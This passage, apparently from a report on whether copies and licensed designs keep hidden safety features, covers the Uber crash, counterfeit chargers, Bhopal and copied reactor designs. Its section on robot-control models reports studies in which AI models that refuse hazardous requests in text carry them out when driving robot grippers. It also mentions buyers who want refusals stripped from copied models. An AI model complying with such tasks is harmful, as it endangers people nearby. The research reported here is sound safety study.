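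A security flaw doesn't prove that a robot was copied. Robots designed from scratch can also have unprotected radio links or weak passwords, and two unrelated robots can share a flaw because their makers bought the same component.

### Waymo, Uber and the Tempe crash

Waymo, the self-driving company that began at Google, sued Uber in February 2017. It alleged that Anthony Levandowski, one of its engineers, had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before he left to start a company that Uber then bought. Some files concerned lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets. In a February 2018 settlement, Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its products.

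Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google. His plea is good evidence that he took confidential material, but it doesn't show that Uber's cars contained a Waymo design. Public accounts of the dispute don't describe a safety feature that Uber copied or left out.

On 18 March 2018, about five weeks after the settlement, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. Volvo had built it with City Safety, a collision-avoidance function that includes automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled City Safety when the automated system was driving but left it working when a person drove.

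Uber had a technical reason for this. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Uber also restricted its own system's emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to a preliminary report quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2018). The report was by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to intervene.

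Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg. Each time, it treated her as a new object and lost track of her earlier path, so it couldn't predict the collision. About one second before impact, it calculated that the car could no longer avoid her. Braking could still have reduced the force of the collision, but a feature meant to prevent overreactions to false alarms delayed braking for one second. The driver started steering less than a second before impact and braked only after hitting her.

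NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Uber lost Volvo's automatic braking feature when it combined two systems that it was entitled to use. No finding links the crash to copied Waymo designs. The case still matters to anyone assessing a copied vehicle, because the parts for automatic braking remained in the car. An inspector who compared its hardware with an ordinary Volvo's would have found them, but would have had to check the car under computer control to learn that they were switched off.

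### Drones copied between states

Governments also copy each other's military drones. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011 and displayed what it called a copy in 2014. The United States has since built LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136. Russia makes its own version of the Shahed with Iranian help, so its engineers could ask the designers questions, which engineers working only from a captured drone couldn't do.

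The relevant safety features include those that control what a drone does when it loses its radio link, limit where its software lets it fly, and prevent its warhead from arming near the launch crew. Public accounts of these copies mostly describe their shape, engine, range and price. No public test appears to compare their safety features with the originals', so nobody outside the programmes can say which ones survived. ISO 10218 (*Robotics*, 2025) doesn't provide a benchmark either, because it excludes military and airborne robots, as well as consumer products.

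### Refusals in robot-control models

The evidence is better for robots that run on AI models, although most of it comes from small experiments. Developers often take a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, and train it further to output robot movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model. Any refusals in the starting model would have to survive both the new training and the switch from producing text to producing movements.

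Switching a model from answering in text to controlling a robot can by itself make refusals much rarer. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading chat models five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. They left the weights unchanged and varied only whether the model answered in text or controlled a two-armed robot.

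| How the model responded | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
| Written plan for a robot | 84% |
| Program that controls a simulated robot | 25% |
| Direct control of the simulated robot's grippers | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |

Tests with a physical robot gave similar results. Six of the models refused in 18% of the 612 trials in which they directed its grippers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, did not refuse in any of its robot trials.

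Some of these failures were errors of visual recognition. One model, for example, never recognised a baby doll as a doll. But such errors can't explain why giving the models a list of the objects made no difference. The models declined to put a lithium battery pack in water in 68 of 70 samples when they wrote plans for a robot, but never when they had the same list and controlled the simulated grippers. Sun and colleagues also found that in the 174 physical runs where a model complied with the burner request, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models raised those dangers in text.

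The experiment used one wording per task and few trials per combination of model and task, so the exact percentages could easily change, but the overall drop is large enough to take seriously. Even if a company copies a chat model's weights exactly and connects them to a robot, the robot may not refuse what the chatbot refused.

Refusals can also weaken before a model moves anything. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested refused less often when asked to locate something in an image than when asked a question about it. Robots often have to locate an object before picking it up.

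Some models trained to control robots output only movements, so they can't decline in words. Karne and Balaji (2026) tested two such models in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*. They took five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, and added either a harmless or a harmful reason to the instructions. One model, π0.5, completed 97% of the tasks with a harmless reason and between 95% and 97% with a harmful one, even when the instruction stated the harm bluntly.

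The other model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of the harmful requests, but it also failed every time the added reason was harmless, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence. A tester who tried only harmful requests would have mistaken these failures for refusals.

Karne and Balaji then trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions using the models' internal activity. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For harm stated as a plain fact, the classifier scored 1.00 on both vision-language models, but 0.83 on π0.5 and 0.80 on OpenVLA-OFT, the robot models built from them. The drop was larger when the instruction only implied the harm.

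This suggests that robot training obscures information a safeguard could use, but it doesn't measure whether the models refuse less often afterward. A classifier that only looked at which words appeared did about as well as the classifiers for the original models, so part of the signal may have been vocabulary. Judging by their names, the starting models had no chat safety training, so they may have had few refusals to lose. A direct test would start with a vision-language model that reliably refuses, train it to control a robot, and give it the same harmful requests before and after.

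Developers can train robots to refuse tasks, and in one experiment this worked very well. *HazardArena* (2026) compared two versions of π0, another robot-control model, on a physical robot. One was trained only on safe tasks, while the other's training also included examples of refusal. Both were then tested on harmless and hazardous versions of similar tasks, such as handing something to a baby or putting something into an electrical outlet.

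| Training | Harmless tasks completed | Hazardous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Safe tasks and refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The version trained only on safe tasks could also apply the movements it had learned to dangerous tasks, though it completed those somewhat less often. *HazardArena* cautions that a robot that rarely completes dangerous tasks isn't necessarily refusing them, since it may just be clumsy. Clumsiness can't explain this result, because the version trained with refusals was slightly better at the harmless tasks.

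## Imitated and counterfeit products in other industries

Few public tests compare a copied robot with its original, but laboratories have tested copies of simpler products for years. The evidence is best for phone chargers. People also often cite self-balancing scooters and two early Chinese cars as unsafe copies, though copying may have had little to do with these products' failures. Generic medicines are copies too, and regulators hold them to the original's standard.

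### Phone chargers

An iPhone adapter turns mains electricity, at 100 to 240 volts, into 5 volts, which is safe to touch. A transformer inside it passes energy between two coils of wire through a magnetic field, so the phone gets power without a direct electrical connection to the wall socket. The insulation on the wire and the space between the mains and low-voltage sides are physical safeguards. If they fail, the end of the charging cable can carry mains voltage.

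In *Counterfeit iPhone Adapters* (2016), UL, an American company that tests and certifies products, describes two tests of 400 counterfeit adapters bought in eight countries. In one, engineers applied a high voltage between the input and the output and measured how much current got through. Only 3 of the 400 adapters passed. In the other, they measured how much current could leak from the casing or cable through a person, and 12 adapters leaked enough to kill someone.

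The engineers then opened some of the adapters. None of the output coils had triple-insulated wire, which has three layers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the metal. The makers also hadn't separated the two coils properly. UL gives this as the major reason for the failures.

A buyer couldn't have seen any of these defects from outside. All 400 adapters carried a fake UL mark, so checking for the mark wouldn't have helped. The price was a better clue, since counterfeits often cost as little as a dollar and the real adapter cost about $20.

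UL sells certification and was investigating the abuse of its own trademark, so it had an interest in the result. But Electrical Safety First, a British charity, found much the same thing in 2024 when it tested 116 copies of Apple's newer 20-watt charger with an independent laboratory. According to the charity's report, *Leading the Charge*, every charger failed at least one safety test and 107 failed the high-voltage test. Apple supplied the chargers, and the report doesn't show that they were typical of the copies on sale.

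Of the 116 chargers, 56 were counterfeits with Apple's trademarks and 60 were lookalikes that copied only the design. The charity also divided both kinds into British and European models. In each of the four groups, between 87% and 100% of the chargers failed the high-voltage test, so faking the trademark seems to have made little difference to the insulation.

The laboratory examined 22 of the chargers more closely and found that 68% contained pieces of metal that served only to add weight. A genuine charger has more and larger components than a fake, so the copiers added the metal, at some expense, to keep buyers from noticing the difference in weight. Some of the weights were so close to live parts that they narrowed the gap protecting the user, which buyers couldn't check.

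Electrical Safety First's *Counterfeit and imitation Apple chargers* describes an earlier test of 64 copies, in which the charity found no such weights. Of those chargers, 37 (58%) failed the electrical test, compared with 92% in 2024. The charity considers the weights a major cause of the increase.

How many people these chargers have killed is less clear. UL (2020) attributes at least two deaths to fake Apple chargers, but UL's 2016 paper describes what appear to be the same cases more carefully. Thailand's telecommunications regulator concluded that a man found dead in 2013 had been using a non-Apple adapter that was improperly shielded or grounded. In an Australian case, the adapter lacked safety certification, which doesn't prove that it was a copy.

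### Copied, or just cheap?

The counterfeits may have failed because they were cheap rather than because they were copies. Regulators and consumer groups have also tested chargers without looking specifically for fakes, and many of those are dangerous too.

Hungary's consumer regulator tested 92 types of USB charger from electronics shops, small shops and online sellers, and 74 failed (NATCP, 2026). The failure rates in the previous three years were 85%, 92% and 87%. In a 2019 European campaign, 23 of 38 USB chargers didn't comply with the rules, according to Belgium's economics ministry, FPS Economy. The main defects included inadequate spacing between electrical parts. The Brussels Times' *Half of all cheap USB chargers are defective, Test-Achats says* covers a Belgian consumer group's test of 51 cheap chargers, including both originals and imitations.

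| Tester | Chargers tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| UL, 2016 | Counterfeit Apple adapters | 397 of 400 |
| Electrical Safety First, 2017 | Counterfeit and imitation Apple chargers | 63 of 64 |
| Electrical Safety First, 2024 | Counterfeit and lookalike Apple chargers | 116 of 116 |
| European campaign, 2019 | USB chargers in general | 23 of 38 |
| Test-Achats | Cheap USB chargers | About half of 51 |
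| NATCP, 2026 | USB chargers in general | 74 of 92 |

The copies have the worst results, but the gap is smaller than it appears from UL's 99% alone. The tests also differ. The Hungarian laboratory checked plug size as well as insulation, so some chargers may have failed for reasons unrelated to the transformer. And a regulator trying to remove dangerous chargers from sale has little reason to choose a representative sample.

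A laboratory could separate the two explanations by buying copied chargers and chargers their makers designed themselves, across the same range of prices, and testing them all the same way. If the copies failed more often than other chargers at the same price, copying would be the more likely cause. If both groups failed equally often and failures fell as the price rose, the cause would be cost.

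The Test-Achats results come closest to this comparison. Four in five chargers made for Apple products failed, compared with two in five universal chargers and one in four of those for Samsung and related brands. All of them were cheap, so price alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But a charger that fits an iPhone isn't necessarily a copy of Apple's, and the three groups were small, with only 51 chargers between them. Low cost seems to explain much of the danger, and copying may add to it, but nobody has measured by how much.

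Cheap chargers can be safe. In *Dangerous phone chargers for sale on online marketplaces*, the British consumer group Which? reports that it found safe models in its own tests. It also bought an apparent counterfeit of an Apple charger on eBay for £11.99, which failed every electrical safety test.

### Self-balancing scooters

A hoverboard is a two-wheeled, self-balancing scooter powered by a lithium-ion battery, which stores a lot of energy and contains a flammable liquid. A well-designed battery pack therefore has a circuit that stops the charging when the cells are full and disconnects them if something goes wrong.

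Hoverboards became popular in 2015, and some caught fire. On 6 July 2016, ten American companies recalled about 501,000 hoverboards. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice, *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016), lists at least 99 reports of battery packs overheating, sparking, smoking, catching fire or exploding. Some of these incidents injured people or damaged property.

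The scooter recall is weak evidence of what happens when factories copy a popular gadget, though it is often cited as an example. The CPSC traced the hazard to the battery packs but did not say whether the makers had left out the protective circuit, used bad cells or supplied the wrong charger. The notice also does not show whether an earlier scooter had a protection that the recalled ones lacked.

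A company with rights to the design had the same problem. In late 2015, Razor licensed inventor Shane Chen's patent on a scooter called the Hovertrax. CPSC's *Razor Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) covers about 28,000 of Razor's own Hovertrax scooters, which lacked UL certification. The recalled scooters cost between $350 and $900, so they weren't cheap like a one-dollar charger.

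The 99 reports amount to about one for every 5,000 scooters recalled. Even if the reports covered only a tenth of the incidents, few owners would have discovered the hazard by riding.

In 2016 UL introduced a standard for hoverboards, UL 2272, which covers the battery, the charger and the rest of the electrical system. Testing them together matters because a sound battery can still overheat with an unsuitable charger. The CPSC told people to stop using hoverboards without this certification, according to News On 6 (2016), an Oklahoma broadcaster. At the CPSC's request, Alibaba also agreed to require certificates from testing agencies for hoverboards that other companies sold on its websites.

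These changes gave buyers a certificate to look for and made uncertified scooters harder to sell. The recall figures don't show how many fires the standard prevented. Estimating that would require the number of fires per scooter in use before and after the standard, counted separately for certified and uncertified models.

### Two Chinese cars in European crash tests

The Landwind, a cheap off-road vehicle made by Jiangling, reached the Netherlands in 2005. ADAC, the German motoring club, crashed one into a barrier at 64 km/h and gave it zero stars out of five, as GoAuto's *Zero-star Landwind* (2005) reports. According to Mail & Guardian's *Chinese SUV’s ‘catastrophic’ crash-test results* (2005), the frame collapsed and engineers had to cut off part of the dummy's legs to get it out.

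One safety feature the Landwind lacked was a collapsible steering column, which folds in a crash so that it doesn't hit the driver. SMMT's *Safer car design has cut road casualties* (2005), an article from the British motor industry's trade association, describes footage in which the car's column struck the driver's head, then broke through the roof.

The Landwind and the Opel Frontera may both descend from Isuzu's design, one of them possibly without permission. European newspapers called the Landwind a copy of the Frontera, but ADAC's later review, *Opel Frontera 1.2 DI Turbo Hybrid 48V Edition eDCT*, mentions that Opel had based the old Frontera on the Isuzu Wizard. Jiangling's predecessor had been building Isuzu trucks under licence since 1984. China Car History's *Crashed Export Dreams* (2021) therefore assumes that Isuzu approved the Landwind, though it cites no agreement.

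The Frontera itself wasn't very safe. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, had tested it three years earlier and given it three stars, among the worst results in that round (GoAuto, 2002). Euro NCAP (2002) called it an old design that "couldn't cope" with the frontal test, in which the driver's survival space collapsed and the steering wheel moved backwards. So a perfect copy would also have done badly in that test.

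The side-impact tests are more informative. Neither car had side airbags, but the Frontera was tall enough that most of the force passed beneath the driver, and it protected him well. The Landwind's dummy took a blow to the head that would have caused serious injuries, so the missing airbags can't explain the whole difference. ADAC pointed out that the Landwind also lacked padding. A test of the Isuzu itself would be a better comparison, since Opel may have made its own changes.

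The Landwind's importer, Peter Bijvelds, fitted a support beam and sent the car to TÜV, a German inspection body, where it met the legal standards. However, TÜV crashed it at a lower speed, and a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. A car travelling at 64 km/h has about 31% more energy than one at 56 km/h, the speed of the frontal test in European law.

The Truth About Cars' *Brilliance Turned Into Meteorite* (2009) accuses ADAC of being too close to German carmakers and repeats a rumour that the Landwind test took place in dubious circumstances. ADAC and its partners did publish the result during the press days of the Frankfurt motor show, when it would do the most damage. Bias might explain that timing, but not why the steering column came through the roof in the test.

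The Brilliance BS6, a Chinese saloon, did only slightly better in June 2007. ADAC's *Brilliance BS6* (2010) gives it one star, with 12 of 37 points for protecting adults and only 4 of 16 in the frontal crash. The passenger compartment was extremely unstable, and the car had no side airbags.

The BS6 is weaker evidence about copying than the Landwind. *Brilliance dull in crash test* (McCormick, 2007) mentions that the car used Mitsubishi engines, but a bought engine doesn't make the body a copy. Unless someone identifies an older car that Brilliance imitated, the BS6 is better evidence that a company new to a market can build an unsafe car without copying another.

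Brilliance then reworked the car, which got three stars a year later, according to DW's *First Cars by Chinese Manufacturer Enter German Market* (2008). Landwind improved more slowly. Its CV9 people carrier got two stars from Euro NCAP (2010), which noted that the car still lacked side airbags and electronic stability control, a system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid.

Three recent Chinese cars, the Aion UT, Geely E2 and Leapmotor B05, got five stars from Euro NCAP (2026) under tougher rules than before. Results still vary among affordable electric cars. The steering-wheel airbag in Dongfeng's small electric Box had too little pressure to keep the driver's head off the wheel, while Euro NCAP gave four or five stars to others, including BYD's Dolphin Surf. These newer cars show that an affordable car can be safe, but nobody has shown that they are copies, so they don't prove that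 copies can be safe.

### Why copiers leave out hidden features

The charger tests suggest a simple economic explanation. A company that copies a product for profit will tend to keep a safety feature only if

cost of the feature < extra amount buyers will pay for it + damages the copier avoids by including it

Suppose better insulation adds 30 cents to the cost of a charger and prevents one serious accident for every million chargers. If each accident causes $5 million of harm, the insulation prevents $5 of harm per charger, far more than it costs. But buyers can't see it, so they won't pay extra for it. If victims recover only 2% of their losses from the copier, the insulation saves the copier 10 cents in damages per charger, which is 20 cents less than it costs. These numbers are invented, but the copier would lose money by including the insulation whenever it pays a small enough share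 of the harm.

That share can be close to zero. The 2016 hoverboard recall included about 70,000 scooters from Hoverboard LLC, which had promised to replace them. CPSC's *Hoverboard LLC Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) now states that the company has gone out of business and that no remedy is available, so anyone who hadn't claimed a replacement by then had to bear the loss. Anonymous counterfeiters are even harder to sue than a defunct company.

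Apple's incentives differ from a counterfeiter's because victims can find Apple, and because a dangerous charger could also reduce its phone sales. When a counterfeit injures someone who believes it is genuine, Apple bears some of the reputational damage instead of the counterfeiter.

The metal weights fit this explanation well. The copiers had studied the genuine charger closely enough to match its weight, and they spent money on the metal but not on the insulation. Some may still not have known what they were leaving out. Triple-insulated wire looks much like ordinary wire, and opening a bad charger won't show whether its maker was careless or ignorant. Electrical Safety First allows for both, though it also says that counterfeiters choose poor transformers deliberately.

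Crash ratings let buyers compare the structural safety of cars, which few can judge by looking. The Landwind entered Europe without the usual crash tests because its importer used an approval procedure for small numbers of vehicles that didn't require them. ADAC's crash-test result then helped drive it off the market. According to China Car History, Dutch buyers registered 57 Landwinds in 2005 and 19 in 2007, although reviewers also disliked its engines and assembly.

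Some buyers of copied AI models would pay to have the safety feature removed because they want a chatbot that never refuses, whereas nobody wants a charger that might electrocute them. The person harmed by the chatbot's answer may be a stranger rather than the buyer. Better information about safety features wouldn't change what these buyers want, although it would help a hospital or school that wants refusals and can't tell whether a model has them.

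### Generic medicines

Generic medicines show that copying a product without its maker's help doesn't always remove hidden protections. A generic is a copy of a drug whose patents no longer keep competitors out. The manufacturer usually works from public information and samples of the original, without the inventor's production records. Generics are often much cheaper than the originals, and patients can't see whether a tablet contains the right dose.

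A regulator requires evidence before anyone can sell a generic drug. In the United States, a generic must normally have the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original. Its maker doesn't have to repeat the original's large clinical trials but must show that the drug reaches the bloodstream in about the same amount and at about the same rate.

Researchers usually show this by giving both versions to a group of volunteers and measuring the drug in their blood. They divide the generic's average by the original's and calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range that reflects the uncertainty in the measurement. The whole range has to lie between 80% and 125%. A generic that delivers 95% as much of the drug as the original, with a range of 88% to 103%, passes. One that delivers 84%, with a range of 77% to 92%, fails even though its average is above 80%. A generic that is 20% weaker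 than the original would almost certainly fail, although people sometimes think the rule allows it.

A generic drug's label generally has to carry the original's warnings, and its maker has to update them when the original's warnings change. Most people who copy software have no such duty, which is one reason so many of the copied programs still had flaws the original developers had fixed.

Approval doesn't ensure that every batch of a drug meets the standard, so the system also depends on honest records and factory inspections. In 2013 the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generics, pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the regulator.

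Producers can also cheat a test that measures the wrong thing. UL's 2020 paper describes how some producers of watered-down milk added melamine, a chemical banned from food, to make the milk appear to contain more protein. The contaminated milk sickened thousands of babies in China. Measuring the drug in a volunteer's blood is harder to cheat this way because it checks whether the medicine delivers the right dose to the body.

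## Licensed designs and plants in other industries

A licensee, unlike most makers of generic medicines, has the original designer's help, but safety features can still disappear after the handover. The clearest cases are a pesticide plant in India and two families of nuclear reactor.

### The plant at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, more than 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid used to make pesticides, escaped as gas from a plant in Bhopal. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) estimates that 3,800 people died immediately, mostly in the slum next to the plant. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American company Union Carbide held 50.9% of the shares. Union Carbide also made MIC at Institute, West Virginia, so investigators could compare the two plants.

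Under a 1973 agreement, Union Carbide gave its Indian subsidiary the basic plan of the process, and the subsidiary took on the detailed design, most of which was drawn by an engineering firm in Bombay. In the later lawsuits, the victims' lawyers said that an engineer assigned by Union Carbide had supervised nearly all the detailed work and that nothing of substance had changed from the American plan. Union Carbide replied that none of its American engineers had approved the drawings. Judge Keenan (1986), in *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster*, thought the company's argument was stronger, but he was deciding only which country should hold the trial and made no finding on liability.

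The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes the Bhopal plant's design as similar to that of the Institute plant. But the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* reports that the Indian government's investigators hoped to prove Union Carbide had taken "major design shortcuts" at Bhopal by leaving out safety features that the Institute plant had.

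Two of the alleged differences are specific enough to examine. The first is instrumentation. Press reports said that Institute had a computerised early-warning system and Bhopal didn't. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Bhopal*, call this a red herring, because a computer can't replace responsible operators and because dust, humidity and an erratic power supply made electronics less reliable in India. Their concern about the electronics is reasonable, and a faithful copy of Institute's system might have worked badly in Bhopal. But they also recommend an automatic alarm for rapid changes in pressure. Even a simple alarm could have given the staff more time. The pressure in the tank rose from 10 to nearly 40 pounds per square inch between 11 p.m. and 12:40 a.m., and the staff who saw the first reading assumed the gauge was faulty.

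The other difference was in the scrubber, a tower that neutralises escaping gas with caustic soda. *The Crime of Union Carbide 04*, published by campaigners for the victims, gives its capacity as 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) an hour at Institute and 21,000 pounds (about 9.5 tonnes) an hour at Bhopal. At Bhopal roughly 40 tonnes escaped in about two hours, an average of about 20 tonnes an hour. If the campaigners' figures are right, Institute's scrubber might have handled that average flow, while Bhopal's could have treated less than half of it. But the gas was so hot that neutralising it might have raised the pressure further.

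### What the operators had switched off

Bhopal's design included several other protections, and hardly any worked that night. Most details in the table come from Ayres and Rohatgi.

| Protection | What the design provided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Kept the MIC near 0°C, and always below 15°C | Off for months; the tank was at about 20°C |
| Spare tank | Could take MIC from a tank in trouble | Nearly empty, but nobody opened the valve |
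| Scrubber | Neutralised small or moderate leaks | Off for three weeks |
| Flare | Burned escaping gas | Out of action for three months, with a section of pipe missing |
| Water curtain | Reached 12 to 15 metres | The gas came out at 33 metres |
| Siren | Warned staff and neighbours | Staff turned the public siren off after five minutes |

The water curtain was designed too low. The flare was too small for a leak of this size, and Ayres and Rohatgi believe that lighting it would have caused an explosion. So some of these protections would have failed even if the staff had maintained them perfectly.

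Refrigeration was probably the most valuable of these safety features. One of the possible runaway reactions in stored MIC is up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C, so a cold tank would have given the operators much more time. Union Carbide's manual required the cooling, and the Indian copy of the plant had the equipment when it opened. The managers apparently disconnected it later to save electricity, and Broughton adds that someone drained the coolant for use elsewhere in the plant.

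Staffing standards also fell. The first technicians had studied chemistry or chemical engineering and received six months' training, and the company sent 40 employees to Institute. When the plant began losing money, the company relaxed these requirements. *The Bhopal disaster 1984* (Eckerman, 2006) reports that managers cut the operating shifts from twelve to six and the maintenance shifts from six to two. These figures presumably count the workers on each shift.

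Union Carbide also knew about some of the problems. In 1982 three of its experts visited Bhopal and reported that workers were cleaning filters without first inserting a slip blind, a metal plate that seals off the rest of the pipework. The last American employee left Bhopal that year. The plant's manager later said he had dealt with all the experts' recommendations, but the worker who washed the pipes on the night of the accident said nobody had inserted the plate.

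Local inspectors were unlikely to notice. The state had 15 of them for 8,000 factories, and each was supposed to visit more than 400 a year by public transport. They regarded the Union Carbide plant as a model of safety.

### The sabotage claim

Investigators agree that water probably started the reaction, but they disagree about how it entered the tank. Many think it came from the pipe-washing. Union Carbide later argued that a disgruntled employee had connected a hose directly to the tank to spoil a batch of chemicals.

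The company's case depends partly on problems with the washing theory. IChemE, the British-based institution of chemical engineers, lists three: the water pressure seemed too low, closed valves would have blocked the water, and investigators found no water when they drilled into the connecting pipe two months later. IChemE replies in its bulletin that nobody knows which valves the workers opened that night, and that the hot gas could have cleared the pipe.

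The evidence for sabotage also has weaknesses. It comes from a report that Union Carbide commissioned. Ashok Kalelkar presented the theory in 1988 as an independent consultant, but CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* notes that he had belonged to the company's investigating team. The plant's manager said there was "no direct evidence" of sabotage, according to the newspaper article *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*. S. Varadarajan, the Indian government's chief investigator, rejected the theory outright.

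Sabotage would explain the water, but not why the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were all out of use beforehand. Either way, the plant had already lost most of its protection against a reaction in the tank.

The Institute plant had safety problems too. On 11 September 1984, less than three months before the disaster, Union Carbide's management received a survey warning that a cooling-water leak could start a runaway reaction in a storage tank there, according to *Rethinking Bhopal*. In 1985 a leak of another chemical at Institute put about 100 people in hospital. The site kept storing MIC until 2011, according to *Hazard Concerns* (Tyabji, 2012). An exact copy of Institute would have been safer than the Bhopal plant of December 1984, but it would still have had a large tank of MIC.

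### The Korean reactor and its American ancestor

South Korea learned to design large reactors from Combustion Engineering, an American company that later became part of Westinghouse. Under a licence agreed in 1987, Korean engineers worked with the Americans on two reactors at Yonggwang. They later developed the APR1400, drawing heavily on Combustion Engineering's System 80+, which the American regulator certified in 1997.

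In December 2009 a Korean group led by the utility KEPCO won a contract to build four APR1400 reactors in the United Arab Emirates. The contract was worth $18.6 billion, according to The Korea Times (2011). Areva, the French company that lost the bid, attacked the design's safety, and its chief executive, Anne Lauvergeon, compared the reactor to a car without airbags or seat belts. Areva's own reactor had a core catcher and a double containment, both of which the APR1400 lacked.

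A *core catcher* is a structure beneath the reactor that spreads out and cools the fuel if it melts through the steel vessel. *The findings of the review of the MCCI phenomena* (2017), by the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, in which national regulators compare new reactors, explains that without cooling, the molten fuel can erode the concrete floor and release flammable gas, threatening the containment. The *containment* is the sealed building that holds in radioactive material. A double containment has a second wall, which can also protect the reactor from a plane crash.

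The Korean side replies that other features serve the same purpose. In a severe accident, operators can flood the cavity around the reactor vessel to cool the steel from outside and keep the molten fuel in. If the fuel still gets through, it falls into the water. But cooling from outside gets harder as reactors get more powerful, and hot metal falling into water can cause a steam explosion. The designers also tried to make a meltdown less likely, for example by injecting emergency water directly into the vessel.

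Areva compared the APR1400 with a French competitor, so its comparison doesn't show whether the Korean designers lost any safety features when they adapted the American System 80+. Like the APR1400, System 80+ had no core catcher and relied on flooding the cavity. But the Korean designers did give up one of its containment walls. System 80+ had a steel sphere inside a concrete building, whereas the data sheet from the IAEA (2020), the United Nations' nuclear agency, lists a single containment for the APR1400. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, wrote that the APR1400 had a "robust double containment", but it may have been describing an earlier version of the design.

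Dropping the wall didn't necessarily make the reactor unsafe. In 2019 the American regulator certified a version of the APR1400 with a single containment and no core catcher. But regulators and customers elsewhere wanted more protection. The Emirati contract required extra strength against aircraft impact, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi power plant will have higher safety standards*.

For Europe, the Korean operator KHNP developed a version called the EU-APR. KHNP's *Major Characteristics of EU-APR Reactor* compares it with the standard design.

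| | Standard APR1400 | EU-APR |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft crash | Left out of the design because of its low probability | Double containment and reinforced auxiliary building |
| Independent sets of safety pumps and pipes | 4 | 4 |
| Independent electrical supplies for them | 2 | 4 |
| Radiation limit for a large pipe break | 250 millisieverts in two hours | 5 millisieverts |

Four sets of pumps share only two electrical supplies, so one electrical failure can disable half the pumps. The radiation limits are based on different assumptions about how much radioactive material escapes, so the 50-fold difference between them doesn't mean that the European version is 50 times safer.

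The EU-APR also has a core catcher, and it passed a review by Europe's electricity companies in 2017. Korean engineers could evidently build the features that Areva said were missing. They had left these features out of the standard design because its regulators accepted other solutions and the extra concrete and equipment cost money. A Seoul National University lecture on a later Korean concept, iPOWER, lists both a core catcher and external cooling of the vessel, so its designers apparently see some value in having both.

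A good design also depends on the parts that go into it. In 2013 Korean authorities found that a testing company had faked safety results for cables in several reactors. Cables intended for the country's first two APR1400s then failed new tests, and KHNP had to replace them, which delayed the reactors. The drawings had specified cables that would survive an accident, so comparing them with the American drawings would not have revealed the problem.

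### India's reactors after Canada left

India's experience is a harsher test because Canada, which owned the design, stopped cooperating halfway through. Canada had supplied an early version of its CANDU design, which uses natural uranium and heavy water, for two reactors in Rajasthan. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from another reactor that Canada had provided. Canada suspended its help and formally ended it in 1976. India finished the second Rajasthan reactor on its own and then built more of the same type.

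The first Rajasthan reactor developed cracks in one of its end shields, the structures that close off the reactor vessel, and spent years shut down or at reduced power. The loss of Canadian help probably made repairs harder. But the Canadian prototype, Douglas Point, was also unreliable and closed in 1984, so the design may have caused part of the trouble.

India's later reactors have more protection than the ones Canada designed for it. The Canadian-designed reactors at Rajasthan stopped the nuclear reaction mainly by draining heavy water out of the vessel. At Narora, which began operating around 1990, Indian engineers installed two separate fast shutdown systems and a full double containment. Canada's own newer reactors also had two shutdown systems. The Indian engineers reached a similar design without Canadian drawings, so they must have understood the hazard as well as the equipment.

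Some safety information reached India anyway. In August 1983 a pressure tube, which holds fuel and hot coolant, burst at Canada's Pickering station. The tube was made of the same alloy that India used in its early reactors. The accident was public, and India eventually changed to the alloy that Canada had adopted. An operator with full access to Canada's inspection results could have acted sooner.

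Narora also had India's most serious reactor accident. On 31 March 1993, two turbine blades broke in the first unit. Leaking hydrogen and oil caught fire, the fire burned through the power cables, including those for the backup supplies, and the unit had no electricity for about 17 hours. Operators kept the reactor cool with diesel-driven fire pumps. The physicist M. V. Ramana, a critic of India's nuclear programme, writes that the company that designed the turbine had warned of cracking blades in 1989 and recommended a change, but the operator hadn't made it. If so, this part of the accident had nothing to do with Canada's withdrawal, since the operator received the warning and nobody made it act.

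India's nuclear regulator was in a weak position to do so because it answers to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also heads the government department that owns the operator. India's national auditor criticised this lack of independence in 2012.

### The trains at Wenzhou

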